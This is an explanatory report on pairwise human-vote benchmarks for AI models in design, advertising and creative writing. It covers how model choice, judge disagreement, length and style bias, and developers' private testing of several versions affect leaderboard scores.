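| Qwen3.8 Max | 39% | 35–44% | 1434 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12% | 9–15% | 1121 |

Gestalt is a "stealth" entry, meaning its maker has not announced it publicly. Its 90% win rate is an average over all opponents, while the 61% in the advertising benchmark is for the best model against the worst, so the two aren't directly comparable. The score gap between first and last place is a fairer comparison. It is 810 points on the design benchmark, which implies that Gestalt would beat DeepSeek V4 Pro about 99% of the time, and 78 points on the advertising benchmark.

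The human designs and Claude Fable 5.2 scored too closely to rank one above the other. Gestalt is clearly ahead of both, and its score implies it would beat the human design about three times in four. The comparison uses particular human designs for 33 briefs, so it doesn't show how the AI systems would do against the best designer a client could hire. The published intervals are about as wide as they would be if the votes were independent, so they probably don't account for how much the results would change with different briefs.

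Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and the four models between them are within 75 points of each other, almost the same range as all 16 models in the advertising benchmark. The next model, Qwen3.8 Max, is 204 points below the lowest of these six. If Contra Labs had tested only those six, it too could have reported little difference between them.

### How the choice of entrants affects the spread

Arena's rankings for creative writing show the same effect on a much larger scale. In March, Arena (2026) listed 318 models with scores from 932 to 1487. That 555-point gap implies that the top model would beat the bottom one 96% of the time. In the 22 November list of 425 models, the top 15 were within 43 points, so the first would beat the fifteenth only 56% of the time. The same kind of vote can therefore make models look almost equal or very different, depending on which ones the organisers include.

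A narrow choice of models can't explain the advertising result, though, because the benchmark included the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the creative-writing ranking that Arena (2026) published in November, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 61st and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 362nd. Yet the professionals ranked a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro low for campaign ideas, near GPT-3.5 Turbo.

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, reported in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (May 2023) that GPT-4 won 79% of its decided comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4's early versions now rank around 300th for creative writing, below most of the models in the advertising benchmark. Those newer models should have beaten GPT-3.5 Turbo more easily than GPT-4 did, but the best of them won only 61% of the time. The two results involve different voters and different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the requests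 in 2023 were not all creative. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the gap between an old model and a newer one doesn't show in one-sentence ideas.

### How richer outputs separate models

A website gives voters much more to judge than a sentence does. A designer can look at the layout, typography, pictures and wording, and may notice at once that a menu covers the headline. If one model is slightly better at each of these, its advantages add up.

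In a simple version of this argument, a voter adds up impressions of n independent features, each of which slightly favours the same model but also varies at random. The total advantage grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with its square root. If one feature alone would give a model a 61% win rate, four would give it 71% and 16 would give it 87%. The true effect should be smaller because real features are not independent. A voter who dislikes a model's whole style will dislike it in every feature. But the calculation shows how models that are nearly tied on one sentence could be far apart on a finished campaign.

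Several current models appear both in Arena's November ranking for creative writing and in the design benchmark.

| Model | Arena creative-writing score | Average win rate for design |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1525 | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1521 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1518 | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1518 | 36% |
| Muse Wonder | 1488 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1446 | 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is 79 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro for writing, which implies a head-to-head win rate of 61%. For design it is 592 points ahead, which implies 97%. The wider gap could be due to the different voters and briefs, or to different model settings if the organisers changed them. It can't be due to a different range of entrants, because both comparisons are between the same two models.

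Comparing two rankings from the same site removes some of those differences. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, lists Arena's scores from early September. Claude Fable 5.1 was 3 points behind the older Claude Fable 5 in the overall text ranking but 133 points ahead in the web page ranking, enough to win 68% of the time. The top ten models were within 19 points of each other on coding questions, as close as on other text, but were spread over 172 points on web pages. This suggests that the spread depends more on whether voters can see and try a finished result than on the subject.

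Part of the difference may come from reliability rather than taste. Nearly every voter will reject a web page that fails to load or has buttons that don't work. An advertising idea can't break in this way, so the votes depend more on preference. Two pages can also share the same bland style but differ greatly in how well they work, which would explain why votes on design are lopsided even though, as Dey found, interface designs from different models can resemble one another.

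The 61% figure is a reasonable estimate for one-sentence ideas in 2025, but it may understate how much models would differ on a whole campaign.

### What the current writing rankings add

On 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points in Arena's creative-writing ranking, which implies that it would win about 51 of every 100 decided comparisons between them. Two days earlier, the lead had been 9 points. Tracking changes this small doesn't help an agency.

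The ranking is based on 1.5 million votes, far more than any advertising benchmark has, and it covers current models. But few of the requests behind it resemble an advertising brief. The ranking is most useful for ruling out models that are hundreds of points behind. An agency choosing among the leaders would learn more by trying them on a few of its own briefs.

Gemini 4 Argon ranked second for creative writing but won only 20% of its design comparisons. A team that chose it for landing pages because of its writing rank would be using one of the weakest models in the design benchmark.

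### Votes and advertising results

The professionals in Bhat and colleagues' study picked the response they would choose in a real review. These votes are useful because an idea that colleagues reject never reaches the public. But clients pay for advertising to make people notice a brand, remember it and buy from it, and the votes don't measure whether an idea does any of these.

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked members of the audience to judge advertisements. In their first study, 400 people saw advertisements written by a language model or by human experts for readers with particular personality traits. Participants rated how much they liked an advertisement, how likely they were to buy the product and how interested they were in learning more. They also chose between an AI advertisement and a human one side by side. The AI advertisements won 51.1%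 of these choices, and chance could easily explain the difference from 50%.

The second study had 800 participants and added images. Each advertisement used one of four methods of persuasion: authority, consensus (what other people do), scarcity, or an appeal to thinking. AI advertisements won 59.1% of the choices overall and did best with authority (63.0%) and consensus (62.5%). This is good evidence that audiences can prefer AI advertisements to ones by human experts, at least when they see the two together.

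Meguellati and colleagues report a penalty of 21.2 percentage points when participants correctly identified an advertisement as AI-made, although 29.4% of participants chose the AI version despite knowing that AI made it. Recognition may not explain all of the penalty, since people who dislike an advertisement may be quicker to decide that a machine made it. But if recognition does put people off, blind votes overstate how well AI work would do with an audience that knows or guesses its origin.

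Meguellati and colleagues kept their test separate from live advertising so that differences in targeting and delivery would not affect the comparison. They therefore measured choices and stated intentions. Neither they nor Bhat and colleagues measured clicks, recall or sales from live advertising. The votes in both studies can't show whether a model with a higher win rate produces more effective advertising.

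Votes and campaign results are likely to disagree somewhat. Advertising professionals see far more campaigns than consumers do, so an idea that seems stale to a professional may be new to its audience. A wild idea might get press coverage without increasing sales. In Ai and colleagues' study, the position people preferred for an unlabelled advertisement was not the one where they expected to click it most.

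Votes could still predict results fairly well, but a proper test would need a very large audience. Suppose one advertisement gets clicks from 1.0% of viewers and another from 1.1%. A test would need about 163,000 viewers for each advertisement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the winner of the vote also got more clicks in 60% of pairs, it would take about 190 pairs to distinguish this from a coin toss. With that many viewers for each advertisement, the total would be more than 60 million.

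An advertisement's effect on sales is even harder to measure than its effect on clicks, because fewer people buy than click and many buyers would have bought anyway. Agencies could begin more cheaply with advertisements they already plan to test online. They would ask colleagues to vote on each pair before the test, then record how often the advertisement that won the vote also got more clicks.

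## When judges disagree

Suppose half of a group of art directors pick model A's ideas over model B's 80% of the time, and the other half pick B's 80% of the time. If both halves cast the same number of votes, A wins 50% of the comparisons, the same as if everyone had voted at random.

Voters with identical tastes can also produce a 50% win rate. If model A writes the better idea for half of the briefs and model B for the other half, the voters agree on every pair, but neither model comes out ahead.

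If nobody has a preference, an agency should take the cheaper model. If judges have opposite tastes, it should let each team choose its own model. If the models are good at different briefs, it should run both and keep the better idea.

We can distinguish these cases by how often votes agree, but not by the win rate. In the table below, voters who have a preference follow it in 80% of their votes. Two votes then match 68% of the time, because either both follow the preference (0.8 × 0.8) or both go against it (0.2 × 0.2).

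| Reason for the 50% win rate | One person judges a pair twice and picks the same output | Two people judge a pair and pick the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% |
| Two equal groups have opposite tastes | 68% | 50% |
| Tastes are shared, but each model is better on half of the briefs | 68% | 68% |

If organisers only compare different people's votes, they can't tell judges with opposite tastes from judges with no preference. They need several votes from the same person to do that.

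### Measuring agreement

To calculate Kendall's W, the measure of agreement used for the painting experts, analysts add up the ranks that each item received and compare the totals:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of judges, n is the number of items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. If five judges all rank four outputs in the same order, the totals are 5, 10, 15 and 20, S is 125, and W is 1. If they rank at random, W averages 1/m, which is 0.2 for five judges. A W of 0.3 from a small panel is therefore only slightly above chance. The formula (mW − 1)/(m − 1) converts W to the average rank correlation between pairs of judges, which is zero for random rankings.

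Krippendorff's α corrects for chance directly:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's α is 1 when judges agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that. It can be computed even when some judgements are missing, but it is only informative if the items differ. If five evaluators give every web page a 4 or a 5 in no particular pattern, α will be near zero, even though they all think the pages are good.

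### Where design professionals agreed

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* reports that its evaluators agreed more about how faithfully an output followed the brief than about its visual appeal. Its designers expected this, since anyone can check whether a requested headline is there. The paper doesn't give separate agreement figures for each scale, but it describes an advertising image by Flux 2 Pro whose scores for visual appeal ranged from 1 to 4. One evaluator compared the image to luxury fashion photography, while another thought it looked cheap.

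However, ratings for usability and visual appeal had a correlation of 0.818 at the final stage, so evaluators barely separated how well an output worked from how good it looked.

Agreement also changed as the work progressed. The paper gives W for two of its five kinds of work. The table also gives the average correlation between two evaluators, assuming that each W compares five people's rankings of the outputs for one brief.

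| | Finding a direction | Mock-up | Final corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images: W | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Advertising images: average correlation | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Landing pages: W | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |
| Landing pages: average correlation | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The paper gives a plausible explanation. For advertising images, evaluators increasingly looked for visible faults, and the share of their comments about typography rose from 3% at the first stage to about 34% at the last. For landing pages, all four models produced acceptable work by the final stage, so evaluators chose by personal taste.

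These figures are imprecise because they come from five evaluators and six briefs per stage. If everyone ranked at random, the average W for a stage would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. The rise for advertising images is more than twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real, but the fall for landing pages is less certain.

As judges agreed more about which advertising images were better (a rising W), the evidence that the four models' ratings differed became weaker, with the p-value increasing from 0.001 to 0.04. This is consistent with people sharing a taste while different models win different briefs. GPT Image 1.5 had the highest average win rate for advertising images in the first two stages and tied with Seedream 4.5 for the highest in the third. The benchmark's finding that no model led all three stages in any kind of work therefore depends on that tie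 and on the choice of measure.

The paper also calculates α for each model at each stage. Of the 60 values, 37 are below 0.2 and 12 are negative. These values probably measure whether evaluators agreed on which of a model's own outputs were better. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had an α of −0.06 for landing pages at the first stage, where it won 80% of its comparisons. Evaluators agreed that its pages were better than its rivals', even if they didn't agree on which of its pages was best.

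### Taste or carelessness

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* argues that disagreement between professionals "reflects genuine differences in taste, not measurement error". On this view, averaging away the disagreement loses useful information, and developers should make models reliable where professionals agree and easy to steer where they don't.

But low agreement can also come from voters who rush or don't know enough to judge, and researchers who suspect this sometimes remove the people who disagree most. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers left out one whose agreement with the others (0.49) was lower than the others' agreement among themselves (0.56). Removing such a person always raises the average agreement, whether that person was careless or had unusual taste.

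The remaining five judges had an α of 0.47, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two judges picked a side, they usually picked the same one. A tie button can therefore make judges look more divided than they are.

Having the same person judge a pair twice is the best way to distinguish differences in taste from carelessness. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but since people matched their own earlier choices only about two thirds of the time, it suggests that we shouldn't expect two different people to agree much more often than that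 on similar outputs.

Having judges rate the same items twice can help show whether their disagreements are stable or careless. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces, then rate them all again a week later. For the artworks, the correlation between two people's ratings was only about 0.2, which could have been due to carelessness. But the correlation between a person's first and second ratings averaged 0.71, so most of the disagreement was stable.

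Leder and colleagues split the variation in ratings into shared taste (some pictures are more popular with everyone), private taste (a person consistently likes a picture more or less than others do) and error. They then calculated:

share of private taste = private / (private + shared)

Among people who rated by their own taste, the share was 0.74 for artworks and 0.36 for faces. An advertising idea has to suit a brand and a brief, so professionals' tastes in advertising probably overlap more than these students' tastes in abstract art did, though no study cited here has measured this.

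Test items with an obvious answer can also catch careless judges. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were and included some identical pairs. In the first round, judges gave identical pairs the maximum score all 16 times. The same people still agreed less about similarity of meaning (a correlation of 0.445) than of form (0.688), so inattention is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

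Neither check detects voters who are attentive but poorly informed. A voter who doesn't know that IKEA has already run a similar campaign will call the idea fresh both times. Organisers could test for this by giving some voters the missing background and seeing whether their choices change.

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* reports no repeat votes, so its results can't show how much of the disagreement was taste. But each evaluator compared all six pairs of four outputs, so the organisers could partly check this by counting the rounds in which each evaluator made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who clicked at random would do this in about 62% of rounds, and someone with a clear order of preference never would.

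Judges can disagree on single pairs and still produce a stable ranking. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people compared research proposals by four models, and their agreement on which proposal was better was low (α = 0.238). Yet leaving out any one judge did not change the order of the models, because individual differences partly cancel out when the votes are combined.

### Countries, genders and ages

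Bhat and colleagues report that in the advertising benchmark, voters from the United States favoured OpenAI's o3, while those from Australia and the United Kingdom tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat. This could reflect differences in advertising culture, or it could be chance.

The paper's text doesn't give the number of votes from each country. With 3,000 votes from a country, the standard error of each strength would be about 0.10. Within each country, about two thirds of the strengths lay between −0.10 and 0.15, so chance could produce a large part of that spread. A better test would shuffle the country labels among the voters many times, refit the rankings each time and count how often the countries differed at least as much as in the real data.

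The results by gender come with vote counts. Men ranked DeepSeek Chat first, with a strength of 0.23. Women ranked DeepSeek Reasoner first, and DeepSeek Chat can't have scored above 0.10 with them because it wasn't in their top three. DeepSeek Chat's strength therefore differs by at least 0.13 between men and women, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.11, so this is weak evidence that their tastes differ.

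The most extreme scores came from small groups, such as non-binary participants, who cast 128 votes. GPT-4o led among both the youngest voters (192 votes) and those aged 65 to 74 (97 votes), but each model appeared in only about 24 of the younger group's votes and 12 of the older group's, so chance could explain both leads.

### Experts and general readers

Training in writing makes a much larger difference than belonging to any of these demographic groups. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing with 516 general readers who had college degrees. Both groups read pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, without knowing which was by a human and which by an AI model. They judged which was better written and, in separate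 comparisons, which was closer to the author's style.

The models first worked from instructions and 20 sample excerpts. For 30 living authors, the researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on each author's complete works. The table shows how often the AI excerpt won.

| | Experts: quality | General readers: quality | Experts: style | General readers: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and samples only | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
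| Fine-tuned on the author's works | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. Its odds ratio is the square of the odds that the AI excerpt won, so the experts' 74% appears as 8.16. The percentages in the first row are converted from the odds ratios using this relationship.

Before fine-tuning, experts and general readers would have ranked human and AI writing in opposite orders for quality. If a benchmark had mixed the two groups, its win rate would have depended mainly on how many of each it recruited. Experts were much less likely to choose text that an AI detector flagged, partly because it contained more clichés, while general readers didn't penalise it. Fine-tuning removed many of these signs of AI writing.

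Experts agreed with one another more than general readers did. Before fine-tuning, κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 for experts' judgements of quality and 0.08 for general readers'. Two experts picked the same excerpt about 75% of the time, and two general readers about 55% of the time. The general readers may have had more varied tastes, as Chakrabarty and colleagues expected, or they may have read less carefully. Without repeat votes, we can't tell how much each contributed.

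After fine-tuning, the AI excerpts won only 58% of the experts' comparisons for quality, yet agreement among the experts (κ) rose to 0.67. They mostly agreed on which excerpt in each pair was better, but whether it was the AI's or the human's varied from pair to pair. Judges can therefore agree strongly about individual outputs even when the overall result between two sources is fairly close.

The experts were not neutral. They had written the human excerpts, and although they never judged their own, similar training may have taught them to like the same kind of prose. Three of them judged each pair. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) is not a second experiment, but analyses what appear to be the same pairs by majority vote. It finds that before fine-tuning, experts preferred the human writing for quality in 82.7% of pairs. This is higher than the 73% for single votes because a majority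 verdict leaves out the dissenting votes.

A much larger blind test gave a closer result. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) try to explain why such studies conflict. They combined five sets of stories judged by 101 people and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and changes of emotion. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which story that reader would prefer. The readers fell into two groups: one, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes and emotions developed.

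This explanation is sensible, but the data can't fully separate expertise from other differences between the studies. All but 13 of the readers were non-experts or literature students, and 68 were business students from a single study. The critics and professional writers also read different stories and used different scales, which could make their preferences look different even if they had the same tastes.

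### Rankings for more than one taste

The easiest remedy is to publish each voter's results separately, which requires no extra votes. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 people compared AI and human titles for 50 articles. The AI titles won 61.8% of the votes, but five people preferred the human ones overall. If all 21 had shared the same 61.8% preference, we would expect fewer than one of them to prefer the human titles overall, so the breakdown is good evidence that tastes differed. This wouldn't work as well for the advertising benchmark, where a typical voter saw each model only twice.

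Organisers can also publish a separate ranking for each known group. To produce a separate advertising ranking for each of three countries, each as precise as the overall one, they would need about 33,000 votes, three times as many as Bhat and colleagues collected.

Groups that are too small can make tastes look more different than they are. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* divides about 89,000 decided Arena votes on 52 models by language and type of request. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner a high enough chance of winning. The paper reports that five rankings together cover more than 96% of the votes, while a single global ranking covers 21%.

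That comparison favours the five rankings too much, because a vote counts as covered if any one of them predicted it. One ranking with large gaps and another in the reverse order would together cover nearly every vote, even if people had voted at random. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, or about two appearances per model. The paper finds wider gaps between models within languages than within random groups of votes, so language probably matters. But this may be because some models write certain languages badly, rather than because speakers of those languages have different tastes.

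Analysts can instead infer the groups from the votes. A mixture model might assume two groups of voters, each with its own Bradley-Terry strengths. The software starts with a guess, estimates how likely each voter is to belong to each group, and refits the strengths using those probabilities as weights. It repeats these two steps until the results settle. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) lists several papers on related mixtures.

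Identifying which group a voter belongs to requires several votes from that person. In the example with two opposite groups, a voter who picks A once has an 80% chance of belonging to the group that favours A, and one who picks A three times has a 98% chance. But a volunteer in the advertising benchmark cast about 16 votes across 120 possible pairs of models, so most volunteers never compared any given pair.

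Different mixes of tastes can also produce the same ranking. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give an example with six models, a to f. Suppose 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. Each model then beats every later one 60–40, and the Bradley-Terry model puts a, b and c on top. A user from the minority who tries only these three will have tried their three least favourite models. Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a population with the same head-to-head results in which every user's favourite is a, b or c. No method that uses only the head-to-head totals could tell the two populations apart.

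Their alternative chooses a list of k models so that, for any model left out, few users prefer it to every model on the list. Ideally, that share would be at most 1/k, which is a third for a list of three. The number of comparisons each user must make grows roughly in proportion to k. The proven guarantee is about 16 times weaker than the ideal, so it is uninformative for lists of 16 models or fewer. The method did much better than its guarantee in tests based on Arena data, but those tests used partly simulated users.

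In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate model ranking for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. The rank correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 using running Elo scores but only 0.04 using Bradley-Terry strengths. They conclude that overall rankings fail most users.

Noise could explain much of this. There were 20 models, so a user with 40 votes saw each one about four times. If all users had the same tastes and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 Elo-style points, that user's ranking would correlate with the true one at only about 0.5. The difference between 0.43 and 0.04 is also suspicious, since both figures come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual taste. A simpler explanation is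 that its estimates are unreliable with so few votes, because many models will have won or lost every comparison.

One person would have to cast about 11,000 votes for their personal ranking of all 16 advertising models to be as precise as the overall ranking. Comparing only two models is much more practical. If an art director prefers one model's ideas 80% of the time, about 20 votes on different briefs would give a four in five chance of detecting that preference.

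## Length, formatting and selective testing

An art director who picks one model's ideas 80% of the time may like the ideas or just how the model writes. People who vote on chatbot answers tend to favour long, neatly formatted and upbeat ones. Developers can also raise a score by privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the one that did best.

### How much length matters

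Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat app whose users sometimes see two anonymous answers and choose between them. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers that were 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while answers that were 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These results are weak evidence about how length affects votes on ideas that fit in one sentence.

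Users of the app also favoured answers with more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought. It also found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often sent plain text without the marks that the app turns into headings and lists. When Scale AI adjusted for formatting, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth.

### Adding length to the formula

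Analysts can adjust for length by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula, as they do for order effects:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB + γx))

Here x measures how much longer A's output is than B's, and γ is how strongly voters reward length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) defines x as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore gives x = 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but x = 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Headings, lists and other features can each have their own γ and x.

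Suppose models A and B have these results:

| | Votes | Wins for A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's idea is twice as long | 300 | 194 | 64.7% |
| A's idea is half as long | 100 | 45 | 45.0% |
| All votes | 400 | 239 | 59.8% |

A's overall win rate gives it a lead of 69 Elo-style points, but A wrote the longer idea three times as often as B. A's log-odds of winning are 0.60 when its idea is longer and −0.20 when its idea is shorter. The midpoint, 0.20, is the difference in strength, and γ is 1.2. At equal length, A would win 55% of the time and lead by only 35 points.

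The calculation works because each model sometimes writes the longer idea. If A's ideas were always twice as long as B's, analysts couldn't use the votes between them to separate the effect of length from the difference in strength. They would have to estimate γ from other pairs and assume that voters reward length equally across all pairs.

### Arena's adjustments for style and tone

In August 2024, LMSYS applied this method to Chatbot Arena votes, using response length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. It put these features on a common scale to compare their effects. A length difference of one standard deviation had a coefficient of 0.249, enough to raise the win rate of the model with the longer response from 50% to 56% against an equally strong model. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, and each would change the win rate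 by less than one percentage point.

When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent appeal of lists probably came from length. Adjusting for both length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment. They had an AI model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These raw figures exaggerate the effect of tone, because very positive answers may also be longer or come from stronger models. In the full adjustment, the coefficients for tone ran from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive,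 compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji made almost no difference.

Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users had asked the chatbot to mock them and found mild insults disappointing. They also suggest that a neutral tone may seem disengaged in creative tasks, but they don't report separate results for creative requests.

The style adjustment has since become Arena's usual method, and the ranking code that LMArena released in December 2025 includes it. Arena made an exception for its search ranking in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently. In July 2026, Arena added an adjustment for factual accuracy to its text and search rankings.

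### When style is part of the work

These methods estimate which output would win if both had the same length, as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does by adjusting the verdicts of an AI judge. This is usually worth knowing for factual questions. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short, a preference that is hard to defend.

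The case for adjusting votes for length and tone is less clear for creative work, because choosing both is part of a copywriter's skill. If a charity campaign wins because it is moving, adjusting for emotional tone takes away some of the credit it deserves.

Length causes a similar problem. Suppose a model often gives its ideas an unexpected second step, which takes ten extra words. Voters like the second step, but the formula only includes the word count, so it attributes part of the model's advantage to length. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length influenced AI judges because longer answers contained more information. LMSYS warned that length might correlate with quality and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

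The adjusted ranking is therefore more useful to an agency whose staff will rewrite every idea before a client sees it. If the text will go out as the model wrote it, the unadjusted ranking is closer to what the agency needs. Organisers can easily publish both.

### Fixing the format before the vote

Bhat and colleagues' one-sentence format and word limit prevent most differences in length and formatting before anyone votes. Unlike a correction applied after voting, this approach doesn't require assumptions about how voters respond to headings and lists. It doesn't remove differences in tone, and it makes the ability to write briefly part of the test.

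Ideas can still differ in length. When a 49-word idea is compared with a 20-word one, x is 0.42. With γ at 1.2, as in the example, the longer idea would win 62% of the time if the models were equally strong. Requiring 35 to 45 words would keep x below 0.13 and the longer idea's advantage below four percentage points, but some good ideas need only 12 words.

Organisers can also match outputs by length after the models have written them. Hu and colleagues adjust win rates by comparing answers whose lengths fall in the same range. Organisers of an advertising benchmark could do the same by pairing only ideas within a few words of each other in length, although they would have to discard some ideas or ask the models for more.

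Even with a word limit, it makes sense to check whether longer ideas won more often. With 11,012 votes, the standard error of a length coefficient would be about 0.02. The advertising benchmark could therefore reliably detect a length effect a quarter as large as Arena's, but not effects as small as Arena's for formatting.

None of the estimates above comes from votes on stories or advertising ideas alone. The closest evidence is Marco and colleagues' analysis of stories, in which experts and general readers weighted features of the text differently. If they also weight length differently, a single γ for all voters would overcorrect for some and undercorrect for others. Arena's experience with search is another reason not to reuse a coefficient from general chat.

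### Publishing the best of several versions

A developer about to release a model often has several versions that differ slightly in their final training. If a site lets the developer test them all in private and publish only the best score, part of that score will be due to luck.

If the versions are identical, each score equals the same true value plus random error. The error has a standard deviation of about 6 Elo-style points with 3,000 decided votes against evenly matched opponents, and about 11 points with 1,000. The table shows how far the highest score would exceed the true value on average.

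| Versions tested | With 3,000 votes each | With 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 25 points |

The first few extra versions inflate the score the most, and more votes per version reduce the inflation. A 13-point gain is small compared with the full range of a public ranking, but it can move a model up several places near the top.

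In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. They found no private tests by academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site and began asking questions when one of its models seemed to appear too rarely.

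To measure the benefit of repeated entries, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The published intervals imply that two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap less likely to be due to chance.

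### The dispute over the size of the effect

Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing and estimated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten. Arena replied that the gain was around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is close to the 14 points in the table, and the difference could be due to ties, which make scores less variable.

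The two sides were largely measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, points out that the simulation combines luck with real differences between versions. Suppose the true scores of 20 versions have a standard deviation of 26 points, and each version gets 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring version would be about 50 points above the average, but only about 3 of those points would come from luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

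Arena is probably right that luck adds little when there are thousands of votes. But the other 47 points still give a developer an advantage over one who enters only one version. They also measure appeal to Arena's voters, which may not carry over to other people. The version of Llama 4 that did well on Arena, for example, was not the one Meta released for download. Arena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version was also one of the models that fell when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone.

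Singh and colleagues also complained about access to the site's data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 30% between them. To test how useful the data were, they trained a small model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate against another small model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from the site. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena objected that an AI judge had decided these comparisons, so they didn't show a gain in human votes. The experiment does show that training on the kind of requests a benchmark uses can help a lot, which is a good reason for an advertising benchmark to write new briefs for each edition.

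Arena also rejected the claim that its testing policy was "unstated". LMSYS (2024) did publish a policy in March 2024 that described anonymous testing with privately shared results. However, Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that companies could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier wording was not clear enough.

### What has changed since

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if people voted on the model anonymously before its release, and it removes the mark once enough new votes arrive. If the pre-release votes stay in the calculation, new votes reduce any inflation in the score only gradually. An 11-point gain from 3,000 pre-release votes would fall to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to less than 3 points after 9,000 new votes. Calculating the score from new votes alone would remove the gain at once.

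Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, also sets stricter rules for companies that publish a score before general release. These companies must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, compared with 47 on the official list.

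Their main recommendations were to publish every score and to limit each company to testing perhaps three versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither. It still allows several private versions, with no fixed limit, and gives the results only to the developer.

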